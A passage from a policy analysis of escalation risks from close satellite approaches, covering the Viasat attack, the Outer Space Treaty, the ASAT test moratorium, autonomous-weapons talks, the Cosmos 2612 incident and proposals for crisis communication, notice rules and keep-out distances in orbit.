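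The record is much less informative about the most dangerous cases. Chinese researchers counted 14 American approaches to Chinese satellites over two years. Taken alone, those approaches are consistent with up to a 19 percent chance of escalation each. The true chance is surely far lower, since there have been many other approaches and governments have good reasons not to fight over one satellite. But nearly all of these approaches happened when the two governments were not close to war. An approach to an early-warning satellite during a military crisis between nuclear powers may never have happened, and without any cases the formula sets no upper limit on the chance of escalation.

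The reasons countries have held back also matter. If Russia spared Starlink because destroying a few satellites in a huge constellation would achieve little, its restraint is weak evidence of how countries would treat a fleet of six. CNA (2025), an American research organization, similarly expects attacks on scarce satellites in high demand to provoke a stronger reaction than attacks on a large constellation, where losing any one satellite matters less.

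A history of incidents that didn't escalate may make later ones more dangerous. Participants in the Mitchell game worried that the US was getting used to hostile acts that would have seemed very escalatory ten years ago. Governments that learn to ignore close approaches will be less likely to panic over a harmless one, but they would also pay less attention to a satellite preparing an attack. An operator used to being ignored might also go further than other governments will tolerate.

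### The Viasat attack

Raju proposes four parameters for assessing how escalatory an attack on a space system might seem: the target, the capability used, the effects and the consequences. The table applies them to the cyberattack on Viasat's KA-SAT network just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

| Parameter | What makes an attack more escalatory | The Viasat attack |
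|---|---|---|
| Target | The system serves nuclear forces, or the attack breaches a country's territory | A commercial network used by civilians and Ukraine's military; the damaged equipment was on the ground in several countries |
| Capability | A nuclear or kinetic weapon | A cyberattack |
| Effects | Permanent damage, or effects that spread to other countries | Terminals stopped working across Europe, but the satellite was unharmed |
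| Consequences | Deaths, loss of essential services or damage to the environment | Tens of thousands of broadband customers affected |

A cyberattack on a non-nuclear network would normally seem less escalatory than a missile strike, but this one spread to countries that were not fighting. Several governments blamed Russia for the attack. Raju writes that countries have so far answered non-kinetic attacks on space systems only with political measures, mainly public condemnation.

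That response is consistent with a moderate assessment, but it is a weak test of the framework because Raju already knew the outcome when proposing the parameters. The invasion also followed almost immediately, so nobody can tell how Western governments would have reacted to the cyberattack alone.

The framework also has no formula for combining the parameters. Jamming the command link of a warning satellite, as in the worked case, could be reversible and kill nobody, so it might look mild on three of the four parameters. But Raju considers any attack on a nuclear warning or command system extremely escalatory, whatever the method, so the target can outweigh the other three. Raju presents the parameters as a starting point and says that their weights should vary with the countries involved and the political situation. Governments can use them to organize a discussion, but not to calculate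 how a particular leader will react.

### Would a surprise attack in space work?

How a government reacts to a suspicious maneuver also depends on how much it expects to lose by waiting. In 2001 a US commission warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that would destroy the satellites US forces depend on. According to Burdette (2025), who studied whether satellite constellations could withstand Chinese attacks, the conventional wisdom is that offense has an overwhelming advantage. If the conventional wisdom is right, both sides have a reason to shoot first in a crisis.

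*The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) rejects this view. It argues that a surprise attack made sense when a few satellites provided most services, but constellations now spread those services across thousands of spacecraft. SpaceX had more than 11,000 working Starlink satellites in October 2026. If an attacker fired 100 missiles and each destroyed a satellite, the network would lose less than 1 percent of its satellites. The debris would also endanger the attacker's own satellites at similar altitudes.

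A side that strikes first in space could run short of weapons. Gilbert and colleagues cite a report that 12 days of fighting with Iran used up roughly a quarter of America's upper-tier missile-defense interceptors. They expect a space war to be a long contest of jamming, countermeasures and replacement launches, which could leave the side that struck first exposed. They also stress that militaries depend on services, such as communications, that use ground stations, data links and users' terminals as well as satellites. Destroying some of the satellites may not stop the service.

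If they are right, a country that sees a suspicious maneuver can usually risk waiting. In the worked case, a 4.8 percent chance of attack was enough to justify acting because the possible loss was 20 times the harm from a needless response. If a larger constellation reduced the loss to twice that harm, acting would require a 33 percent chance of attack, and most weak warnings would no longer justify a response.

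The best reply is that an attacker may not need lasting control of space. A country invading its neighbor might gain a lot from blinding the defender's allies for two days, even if those allies launched replacement satellites a month later. Some important satellite fleets are also still small. The United States has six main early-warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and six successful attacks could destroy them all. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that anti-satellite missiles offered a plausible way to degrade smaller constellations, such as Russia's 24 navigation satellites. They also acknowledge that US intelligence expects China to seek weapons that can reach geosynchronous orbit.

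A nuclear weapon is another exception, because one explosion could damage thousands of satellites. In *Nuclear blast in space would knock out 13,000 satellites, say researchers*, Physics arXiv Blog (2026) describes a November study of a megaton-class explosion above the South Atlantic. The explosion would disable almost every satellite in low Earth orbit, whereas players in the Mitchell game faced losses in the hundreds. A smaller weapon would probably do less damage. In *Golden Dome must be ready for a nuclear attack in space*, King (2026) worries that an adversary could be tempted to use a nuclear weapon against the planned American missile shield, which would rely on thousands of satellites.

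Russia would lose some of its own satellites if it carried out nuclear attacks in space, but an Atlantic Council report calls it "highly plausible" that Russia would consider them. ISS Tracker summarizes the report in *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns*.

Leaders also act on beliefs that may be out of date. Gilbert and colleagues cite a US intelligence assessment that Chinese planners see American dependence on satellites as a weakness to exploit. If those planners still expect a surprise attack to work, and American commanders know this, an unexplained approach will look more dangerous to both sides, even if the attack would fail.

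Gilbert and colleagues are probably right about missile attacks on very large constellations, but their argument is less reassuring about jamming. They recommend using jamming, cyberattacks and dazzling lasers to blind parts of an enemy's defenses during a strike. These methods create no debris and are often reversible, so a military has fewer reasons to hold them back. They are also most useful just before the strike begins, and a country that knows this may treat sudden jamming as a sign that missiles are about to follow.

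## Which rules and test bans apply to conduct in orbit?

No treaty sets a minimum distance between satellites or requires an operator to get consent before approaching another operator's satellite. International law restricts some military activity in orbit, and a few dozen countries have promised not to conduct one kind of weapons test. These rules and promises don't cover most of the maneuvers that could start a crisis.

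### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars its parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also forbids weapons tests and military maneuvers, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not mention conventional weapons in orbit. The US may therefore keep in orbit the weapons it acknowledged in September 2026, provided they are not weapons of mass destruction.

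The Outer Space Treaty lets a government build a nuclear weapon for use in space and keep it on the ground. If Russia's Sputnik-S does carry a warhead, Russia would break the treaty only by putting it in orbit, and other governments might struggle to prove that it had done so. The treaty lets countries visit each other's bases on the Moon but gives them no right to look inside a satellite. A separate 1963 treaty bans nuclear test explosions in space. The US and Russia belong to it, but China never joined.

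Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for its country's activities in space, including those of private companies, which need its authorization and continuing supervision. Martin and Freeland cite this duty in an article on the law of AI in space. The US government is therefore responsible for all of Starlink's avoidance maneuvers, though no official sees most of them in advance. The treaty does not define supervision. A license and a report every six months may well be enough for a satellite that avoids debris, but they would seem inadequate for one that approached a Chinese satellite without a human command.

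Another treaty, the 1972 Liability Convention, governs compensation. A country must pay for damage its spacecraft cause on the ground regardless of fault, but for damage to another spacecraft only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The treaty does not define "fault". Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, argues for updating the convention because spacecraft increasingly make their own decisions. If well-tested software steered a satellite into a foreign one, the victim would have to show that somebody had been careless. The best evidence would be in flight software and command logs, which the other government has no duty to hand over.

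Article IX is the closest the treaty comes to a rule about approaches. It requires governments to act with "due regard" for the interests of other countries. UNIDIR's *Outer Space Security Lexicon* explains that a government must therefore take other countries' rights into account when exercising its own. If a government has reason to believe its planned activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' peaceful activities, it must consult those countries before going ahead. A government that fears interference may also request consultation.

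The clause grew out of a dispute over Project West Ford, in which the US released hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union had proposed a stricter rule that would have required a country to get other countries' agreement before doing anything that might hinder them. The treaty requires only consultation. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 Space Studies Institute study, describes this as a firm duty that gives other countries no veto.

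Even that duty is easy to avoid. Russia could argue that it had no reason to expect harmful interference because Cosmos 2612 neither touched nor jammed ICEYE-X36. The US could have requested consultation during the approach, but the treaty sets no deadline for a reply, and Cosmos 2612 left after two days.

The consultation clause is hard to apply to automatic maneuvers because it depends on somebody planning an activity far enough ahead to discuss it. A guard satellite that sets off minutes after an alert leaves no time for diplomacy. One sensible reading is that the government should consult when it adopts the rule that triggers the maneuver, since that step is planned. No government appears to have done so.

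*Outer Space, Military Uses of*, an encyclopedia entry by Pobjie, describes space as a domain where international law applies. That law includes the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and its right of self-defense. Governments have not agreed on whether jamming a satellite counts as force, or when approaching one becomes a threat. International Telecommunication Union rules forbid harmful radio interference but leave countries free in their use of military radio. The New START treaty also barred Russia and the US from interfering with the satellites each used to check the other's nuclear forces, until it expired in February 2026.

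### The moratorium on destructive tests

Four countries have destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile since 2007. The debris counts are approximate.

| Country | Date | Altitude | Cataloged debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | January 2007 | About 860 km | 3,500 pieces |
| United States | February 2008 | About 250 km | 170 pieces |
| India | March 2019 | About 280 km | 130 pieces |
| Russia | November 2021 | About 480 km | 1,800 pieces |

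Air drag brings down most low-altitude debris within months or a few years, but much of the debris China created will stay up for decades. After the Russian test, the International Space Station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked capsules.

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the US would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against it, and India was one of nine countries that abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union, though most of these countries had no such missile to test. Of the four countries in the table, only the US had joined.

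Russia and China objected, with some justification, that the pledge let the United States keep missiles it had already shown could hit a satellite. The pledge does not restrict building such missiles, firing them at an enemy's satellites in war, or testing them by flying them past a target. It covers only missiles launched from Earth, so a country could ram its own satellite with a co-orbital weapon without breaking the pledge. It also does not cover jamming, dazzling or close approaches.

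The pledge is easy to verify because its scope is narrow. Anyone with a good radar can detect a cloud of debris, and nobody has to judge the intent of the country that created it. The pledge is also slightly relevant to automation, because satellites have to avoid the debris, as Starlink's did after the Russian test. Fewer tests would mean fewer unexplained movements near important satellites.

### Norms or a treaty?

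Western governments mostly want to extend this approach by agreeing on which behavior is responsible. According to SIPRI, Britain started a UN working group on this in 2021 to try to get past older disagreements. The argument for norms is that the same robotic arm can repair a satellite or break it, so banning hardware would either outlaw repair craft or miss weapons, while observers can at least see how a satellite behaves.

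Russia and China want a treaty that bans weapons in space. They proposed a draft in 2008 and revised it in 2014. In October 2026 Russia again asked UN members to accept legal obligations not to place any weapons in space (RIA Novosti, *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе*, 2026). Both countries worry about American missile defense. A joint statement by Russia and Belarus that month cited the Golden Dome project (Vesti, *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*, 2026). Russia and China also argue that a voluntary norm offers weak protection because a new government can drop it without breaking the law.

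The proposals cover different acts:

| Act | Outer Space Treaty | Test moratorium | Russian-Chinese draft (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a nuclear weapon in orbit | Banned | Not covered | Banned |
| Placing a conventional weapon in orbit | Allowed | Not covered | Banned |
| Destroying one's own satellite with a missile in a test | Consultation may be required | Banned by those who pledge | Not covered |
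| Jamming a foreign satellite | Consultation may be required | Not covered | Unclear |
| Approaching a foreign satellite without consent | Consultation may be required | Not covered | Not covered, unless it amounts to a threat |

Each side prefers a rule that would restrict its rivals more than itself. The moratorium restricts a test that the US had no need to repeat, and the draft treaty would let Russia and China keep their ground-launched missiles while stopping the US from putting interceptors in orbit.

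The United States objects to the draft mainly because compliance could not be verified. The 2014 version has no inspection system and leaves verification to a possible later agreement. Supporters can reply that the Outer Space Treaty's nuclear ban has no inspections in orbit either, and few people would want to abolish that ban. But a conventional weapon would be much easier to disguise than a nuclear one. The draft counts a spacecraft as a weapon if it was "produced or converted" to damage or disrupt other objects, which depends on its makers' intent. A country could, perhaps sincerely, describe a grappling satellite as a debris remover.

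Checking such a claim in orbit would probably require sending an inspector satellite for a close look. A weapons ban might therefore need more of the close approaches that make governments nervous, so it would work best alongside rules on how inspector satellites behave. Supporters of a ban and supporters of behavior rules have mostly treated their proposals as rivals.

Russia and China also sponsor an annual UN resolution urging countries not to be the first to place weapons in space. The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted it again in October 2026, along with a resolution on preventing an arms race, and China's foreign ministry repeated its call for a negotiated legal instrument, Xinhua reported on 30 October. The American announcement a month earlier had undercut the resolution, because a promise not to be first means little once another country says it already has weapons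 there. Russia made this promise in 2004, but the object that one of its satellites released at high speed in 2020 is hard to explain as anything other than weapons work.

On 24 April 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the US and Japan, that affirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and urged countries not to develop weapons designed to break it. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. Russia argued that the text should cover weapons of every kind, but an amendment to that effect failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. A rival Russian resolution failed in May by the same vote. Russia's objection was a poor reason for the veto, because it had already accepted the narrower ban in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The veto did not weaken the treaty legally, but it gave other governments more reason to doubt Russia's commitment to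 it.

The UN now has a single working group on preventing an arms race in space, which replaced two earlier groups, according to WFUNA (2025), a federation of UN associations. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two five-day sessions a year through 2028. Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* recounts that the first session, in April 2025, stalled over the old argument about legal versus voluntary measures. Secure World Foundation said the next session, in July, made "only cautious progress".

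At the third session, in July 2026, many delegations supported sharing more information. Secure World Foundation proposed using Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which governments inform the UN about their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable". Governments could announce close approaches this way, and the UN would pass the information to everyone. The foundation also suggested that countries use the UN's register of space objects to identify satellites that provide essential civilian services. A similar entry could mark early-warning satellites as off limits, though it would also help an enemy find them. The foundation listed refraining from uncoordinated approaches without consent as a voluntary measure, which is further evidence that no binding rule prohibits such approaches.

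### Would rules on autonomous weapons apply to satellites?

The space treaties do not mention autonomy, although two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft made the first automatic docking just 20 days after the Outer Space Treaty took effect on 10 October 1967.

The most relevant talks concern weapons in general. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, although seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on them. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

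An armed satellite would probably fall within the accord's scope. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes a system that combines weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The definition covers every domain and includes systems used only to damage or destroy objects. Uncrewed satellites could therefore count as targets, though the narrower definition China proposed in 2018 would probably have excluded them.

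According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded in September 2026 that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended, so a government could not exempt an armed bodyguard satellite by calling it defensive. The chair also distinguished between systems that attack targets people have picked and systems that choose targets themselves from within a class. On that reading, the description might not cover a satellite ordered to disable one named spacecraft, but it would cover a satellite programmed to disable any foreign spacecraft that came within 20 km.

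Several of the draft's safeguards would be awkward to apply in orbit. One is that countries should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself. But a satellite in low Earth orbit may be out of contact for more than an hour, and self-destruction would create debris. A better design would disarm the satellite unless controllers renewed its permission at each pass. Another safeguard would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter. Satellites circle the planet, so the perimeter would have to move with the weapon or with the satellite it protects.

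In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks countries to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because an object that is military only through its use may have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. A commercial radar satellite that sells images to both an army and an insurer is military only through its use, so the limit would bar autonomous attacks on satellites like ICEYE-X36. The expert group's July 2026 draft did not contain this limit.

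Even a strict agreement would miss most of the moves that could start a crisis. An unarmed escort satellite would fall outside it, and governments could argue about whether a jammer counts as a weapon, since it may not damage or destroy its target. The draft also rests on the law of armed conflict, which applies once a conflict has begun, but most close approaches happen in peacetime. Türkiye stated on record that one of the control measures does not rule out autonomous functions that a person has authorized in advance, including for self-protection. That reading is reasonable for evasive maneuvers, but another government could use it to defend automatic jamming.

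So far, governments discuss weapons in space and autonomous weapons in separate forums. Delegates to the talks on autonomous weapons seem to have had weapons other than armed satellites in mind, as a manual of scenarios prepared for the talks covers air, land and sea, according to UNODA. In a war, existing law would apply to armed satellites without a special rule, because the law of armed conflict regulates new weapons by general principles instead of naming technologies, as Massingham and Stephens point out. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) urge governments to consider AI's technical and regulatory problems as they develop rules for space security.

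### Borrowing from servicing standards

Companies that repair and refuel satellites have written more specific rules for close approaches than governments have. CONFERS, an industry consortium that began with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, published guiding principles in 2018 that call for operations to be consensual, lawful, responsible and transparent. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization issued ISO 24330, a standard for rendezvous and servicing. Both the principles and the standard are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

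Consent is the hardest principle to apply between rival militaries, since a country that wants to inspect a foreign satellite will rarely ask permission. The US, Russia and China already inspect foreign satellites, and none has an obvious reason to stop while the others continue.

The engineering rules could transfer more easily. Spacecraft visiting the International Space Station must follow a path that, if their engines fail, keeps them out of a zone a few kilometers across for at least 24 hours, until controllers clear them to enter. A military could follow the same rule near a foreign satellite without explaining its mission. In low Earth orbit the rule would be demanding. Suppose a visitor is 10 km behind its target, completes 15 laps a day and must not drift all the way to it within 24 hours. By the drift formula used for Cosmos 2612, its average altitude may be lower than the target's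 by at most

10 km / (3π × 15) ≈ 0.07 km

or about 70 meters. A visitor in a closely matched orbit could stay within that limit, and controllers on the other side would then have a day to ask questions, unless the visitor fired its engines.

Outsiders using public data could usually tell whether a coasting satellite had respected a 10 km distance limit, but not a 500-meter one. In 95 percent of quiet cases, day-ahead predictions from that data were within about 1.3 km of the actual separation between Cosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36.

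A single minimum distance between satellites would not work well for every orbit. In geosynchronous orbit, some operators deliberately keep several satellites in the same slot, only kilometers or tens of kilometers apart, and a limit wide enough to prevent eavesdropping would ban this ordinary practice. Governments could set different limits for different orbits, or begin with limits around the few satellites that warn of missile attack. Militaries could also adopt the engineering rules without waiting for a treaty, by writing them into contracts for inspector and bodyguard satellites.

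## How can governments talk during an incident in space?

No rule requires a government to announce that its satellite will approach someone else's, so a government that notices an approach has to ask about it. Suppose the US is in a crisis with Russia or China, and a foreign satellite starts moving toward an American early-warning satellite. American officers need to reach somebody who knows why and get a believable answer before it arrives. In the worked case of Blue and Red, Red's inspector was 19 hours from its pass when Blue's satellite dodged, and Blue's guard then needed only six hours to reach the inspector.

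| Channel | Who answers | How fast | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning to the operator | Controllers on shift, or nobody | Minutes to days | China does not always reply, but it contacted NASA first in 2025 |
| US-Russian hotline | Duty staff, who pass text to leaders | Minutes to deliver, longer for a reply | Washington explained a flight of warplanes in 1967 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (US and Russia) | Staff on duty around the clock | Minutes for a standard notice | Russia gave notice of a missile launch in 2024 |
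| US-Chinese defense telephone link | Officials who must first agree to talk | Hours, days or never | China declined a call in 2023 |
| Embassies and the UN | Diplomats | Days to months | The US protested about Cosmos 2612 after it had moved away |

Of these channels, governments use collision warnings the most. General Stephen Whiting of U.S. Space Command told reporters that the US regularly warns China and Russia when one of their satellites is at risk of a collision, but doesn't always hear back from China (Defense One, 2024). The warnings work best when both sides want to avoid a collision, because an operator can move its satellite without explaining what it is for. Controllers flying a military inspection satellite probably have orders not to discuss it. If the warning goes to a civilian agency, the person who reads it may not know about the mission.

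The hotline between Washington and Moscow carries text rather than speech, which makes mistranslation less likely. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces the hotline to the Cuban missile crisis, which showed how badly leaders needed prompt, direct communication. The best precedent for an incident in space comes from the Six-Day War in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American warplanes were flying toward the ship only to investigate. A similar message could explain why one satellite was about to pass close to another.

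The US and Russia send routine notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up under a 1987 agreement. In November 2024 Russia used the centers to warn the US about 30 minutes before it fired a new missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Relations were very poor at the time, so this is good evidence that the centers work in a crisis if the sender wants to avoid a misunderstanding. But the centers mostly exchange messages in agreed formats, and there is no publicly known format for a satellite approach.

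Defense ministers can also telephone each other. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea and the drone crashed. The two countries' defense ministers spoke the next day, which was soon enough because nobody had died and neither side was about to make another move. A call the next day would be too late if a guard satellite were six hours from arriving.

### Contact with China

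American officials have had trouble reaching China in past crises. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, US officials struggled for hours to get anyone on the telephone. The two militaries set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, just after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials may have wanted to show anger, or may have lacked permission to speak before their leaders settled on a position, and a better telephone line would not fix either problem.

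Contact about collisions has improved more. American warnings used to go from a military operations center through the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing before reaching a Chinese contact, according to thevergetoday's *US and China now have a space hotline to avoid satellite warfare* (2015). The two governments then agreed on a direct link, but it seems to have been for collision warnings and not for crises, because the US Space Force was still asking for a hotline years later. General Chance Saltzman, who then led the service, wanted to "know who we can contact", but Washington had not yet consulted Beijing, according to Payload's *US Considers Space Hotline with China*. Officials still wanted a hotline the following year, according to Defense One's *Space Force* (2024). A Council on Foreign Relations task force has since recommended one too, according to University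 of Arizona's *Space security crossroads report urges US China dialogue*.

At the start of October 2025, China's space agency contacted NASA about a possible collision and wrote, "We would like to recommend you hold still and we'll do the maneuver." A NASA official said this had never happened before, according to Werner's *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* (2025). The message was short and said who would move, which is what the other operator most needs to know. It got through despite the Wolf Amendment, an American law that prevents most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026) reports that Beijing had begun reaching out about possible crashes over the previous year.

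Not every operator has adopted the habit. A newly launched Chinese satellite passed within 200 meters of a Starlink satellite in December 2025, and SpaceX blamed poor coordination. The launch company replied on social media that it was making contact to learn more, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites*. In the night-time test, an American officer could now write to China's space agency, but the agency doesn't command the Chinese military's satellites and might not be able to find out what one of them was doing.

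### Contacts during the Cosmos 2612 approach

Outside analysts anticipated the approach. On 15 October 2026, the day Cosmos 2612 began its final run toward ICEYE-X36, Li (2026) warned in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* that it was getting into position. ICEYE-X36's users may have known less. A Ukrainian official told Novelly that the country's military was unaware of the latest movements, although it had been told of similar ones in the spring and summer. David (2026) reports in *Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite* that ICEYE's American arm said it was "aware of the situation and tracking it closely".

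The American government protested publicly on 21 October, three days after the closest approach, when Cosmos 2612 was almost 500 km away. Livingstone reported in *'The West can't stop me'* (2026) that Washington made the accusation at the United Nations. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, repeated it on X, describing "behaviors consistent with on-orbit weapons operations". An American official also said that Russia had violated "long-established safety thresholds" (webindia123, *US says Russian military satellite exhibiting "threatening behavior" near its "commercial" satellite*, 2026), although governments have never agreed on such a threshold.

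US envoy Steve Witkoff was in St. Petersburg that day for talks with Vladimir Putin about ending the war in Ukraine. An American could have asked about the satellite in person, but neither government has said whether anyone did. No private message to Moscow during the approach has become public either. Governments often keep such messages secret for years, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that nobody sent one.

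ICEYE also had no direct access to the hotline or the risk reduction centers, which connect governments. A company has to persuade its own government to ask on its behalf. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026) predicts more encounters of this kind as the US and its allies include commercial satellites in their war plans.

Russia has also been closing ordinary channels. In 2025 it told the International Telecommunication Union that it would no longer acknowledge jamming complaints from European governments whose satellites serve both civilian and military users, according to The Moscow Times' *European Satellites Are Fair Game for Jamming Over Ukraine War, Russia Says* (2025). It has now told the UN that it will stop reporting its military satellites (Gohd, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, 2026). The UN register, which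 a 1970s convention requires, gives a satellite's owner, orbit and general function. The first satellite Russia left out was Cosmos 2600, launched in February 2026, according to Yam News's *俄羅斯終止向聯合國通報軍用衛星* (2026). Russia presumably also left out Cosmos 2612, launched two months later. Trackers can still follow such satellites, but an officer who sees one moving will have less idea what it is for.

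### What the 1971 agreement requires

An existing agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, signed by the US and the Soviet Union on 30 September 1971, requires each side to notify the other in some of the most dangerous cases. Under Article 3, each must do so immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or its communications, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. Under Article 6, urgent messages are to go mainly over the hotline.

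Article 3 requires the country whose warning system is being interfered with to notify the other. If someone jammed an American warning satellite while a Russian inspector was nearby, Washington would have to tell Moscow. If the inspector had started jamming automatically, Moscow could then say so and switch the jammer off. But Article 3 doesn't forbid the interference or oblige Moscow to explain it. It also may not apply to an approach that has not yet interfered with anything, and China is not a party to the agreement.

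The clause could matter more to Russia than before. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reports an assessment by Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, that only one of Russia's six Tundra warning satellites was still working in December 2025. If that one failed during a crisis, Moscow would lose its satellite warning of missile launches and might well suspect interference. A call to Washington could at least establish whether any American satellite had been close to it.

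Several arms control treaties, including New START, banned interference with the satellites used to verify compliance. Most of those bans have lapsed along with the treaties.

| Agreement | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on nuclear risk | Notice of interference with warning systems | No expiry date; appears to be in force |
| 1988 launch agreement | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Appears to be in force |
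| 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | No interference with verification | Ended in 2002 |
| 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | No interference with verification | Ended in 2019 |
| 2010 New START treaty | No interference with verification | Expired in February 2026 |
| 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty | No interference with verification of limits on underground nuclear tests | Appears to be in force |

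The remaining pledge, from 1974, is narrow. It might protect an imaging satellite that watches a nuclear test site, but applying it to a communications satellite would be a stretch. None of these pledges banned close approaches.

### Advance notice of approaches

Missile launch notices are the obvious model for announcing satellite approaches. In 1988, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches to reduce the risk of nuclear war from "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*). Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls launch notification one of the most important tools for reducing risk. An approach notice could name the two satellites and give the start date, the closest planned distance and the departure date. In the worked case, Blue would have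 known from such a notice that Red's inspector was on its way to another Red satellite.

Other governments could check much of this from the ground. A tracking report in the New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2026 5654 JCO information* (2026) records a 7.19 m/s burn near GEO at 05:18 UTC on 16 February 2026, probably by a Russian Elektro-L weather satellite. If a country had announced a 2 m/s burn for the following day, trackers would soon have noticed the difference, but they could not have checked whether the announced purpose was true.

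A notice also has to reach the radar operators. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian operators took for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the operators.

Militaries that inspect foreign satellites would probably object most to giving advance notice, because a country that knows an inspector is coming can hide what it doesn't want seen. The dispute over whether rules should be binding or voluntary could also get in the way, but a short agreement like the one from 1988 might satisfy both sides because it would be binding without banning any weapons. The 1988 agreement took effect the day the two governments signed it.

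### Keep-out distances

A minimum distance would give controllers time to ask questions, but the distance has to be large. If a satellite is closing at 5 m/s and the two governments need six hours to talk, the conversation has to start when it is

5 m/s × 21,600 s = 108 km

away. The 10 km that governments customarily keep between satellites would leave only 33 minutes. Yet a ban on coming within 108 km would outlaw the shared slots in GEO.

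The larger distance would work better as a trigger for consultation. A satellite could cross it, but an owner that had not announced the approach would have to answer questions. Trackers can easily measure 100 km, even with public data. All three major space powers have reasons to object, since they all approach foreign satellites or want the option. An agreed figure would let the US complain more convincingly about the next Cosmos 2612, but American inspection satellites would have to respect it too.

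### An incidents-at-sea agreement for orbit

In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships and military aircraft, which had been harassing each other on the high seas. The agreement required ships watching the other side to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, but set no fixed distance. It also banned simulated attacks, launching objects toward passing ships and shining powerful lights at their bridges. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to review incidents.

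These rules translate to orbit surprisingly well. Governments could ban simulated attacks, in which a satellite puts itself on a collision course and turns away late. They could also ban releasing objects toward foreign satellites or dazzling their sensors with lasers. Trackers could detect the first two acts fairly reliably, but a laser might leave evidence only on the target.

The annual meetings may be the most useful part, because officers who had already met would know whom to contact during an incident. The meetings would not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, for example, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. A similar forum with China might also be suspended when it was most needed. Beijing suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

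### Satellites declared off limits

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall summarized this proposal as "Don't touch these because you might start a nuclear war". A declaration would help an attacker that wanted to fight a conventional war and did not know which satellites its opponent's nuclear forces relied on. The attacker could then no longer claim to have hit one of those satellites by mistake.

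The main objection to listing vital satellites is that an enemy planning a nuclear first strike would ignore the promise and use the list to choose targets. Listing the big American warning satellites would add little risk, because other governments already know what and where they are. Naming a secret backup, or revealing that nuclear orders depended on one particular communications satellite, would be much riskier. A country could list only its well-known satellites, but that might suggest that attacking the others was acceptable.

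Governments could also follow the model of the old verification pledges, which protected satellites by function without naming them. This avoids revealing which satellites perform that function, but a foreign commander has to guess which ones are protected.

China might object for a different reason, since it would be promising to leave an important part of its enemy's regional missile defenses alone. Governments might also be tempted to protect ordinary military satellites by giving them a small nuclear role. Limiting how many satellites each country could list would reduce that temptation. Trackers could check whether anyone approached a listed satellite, but jamming and hacking would be harder to trace.

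### Responses that are never automated

Governments could also state which actions their satellites will never take without a human order. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a partial precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. For space, governments might promise that their satellites will not jam, strike or approach a foreign satellite unless a person has approved that particular act.

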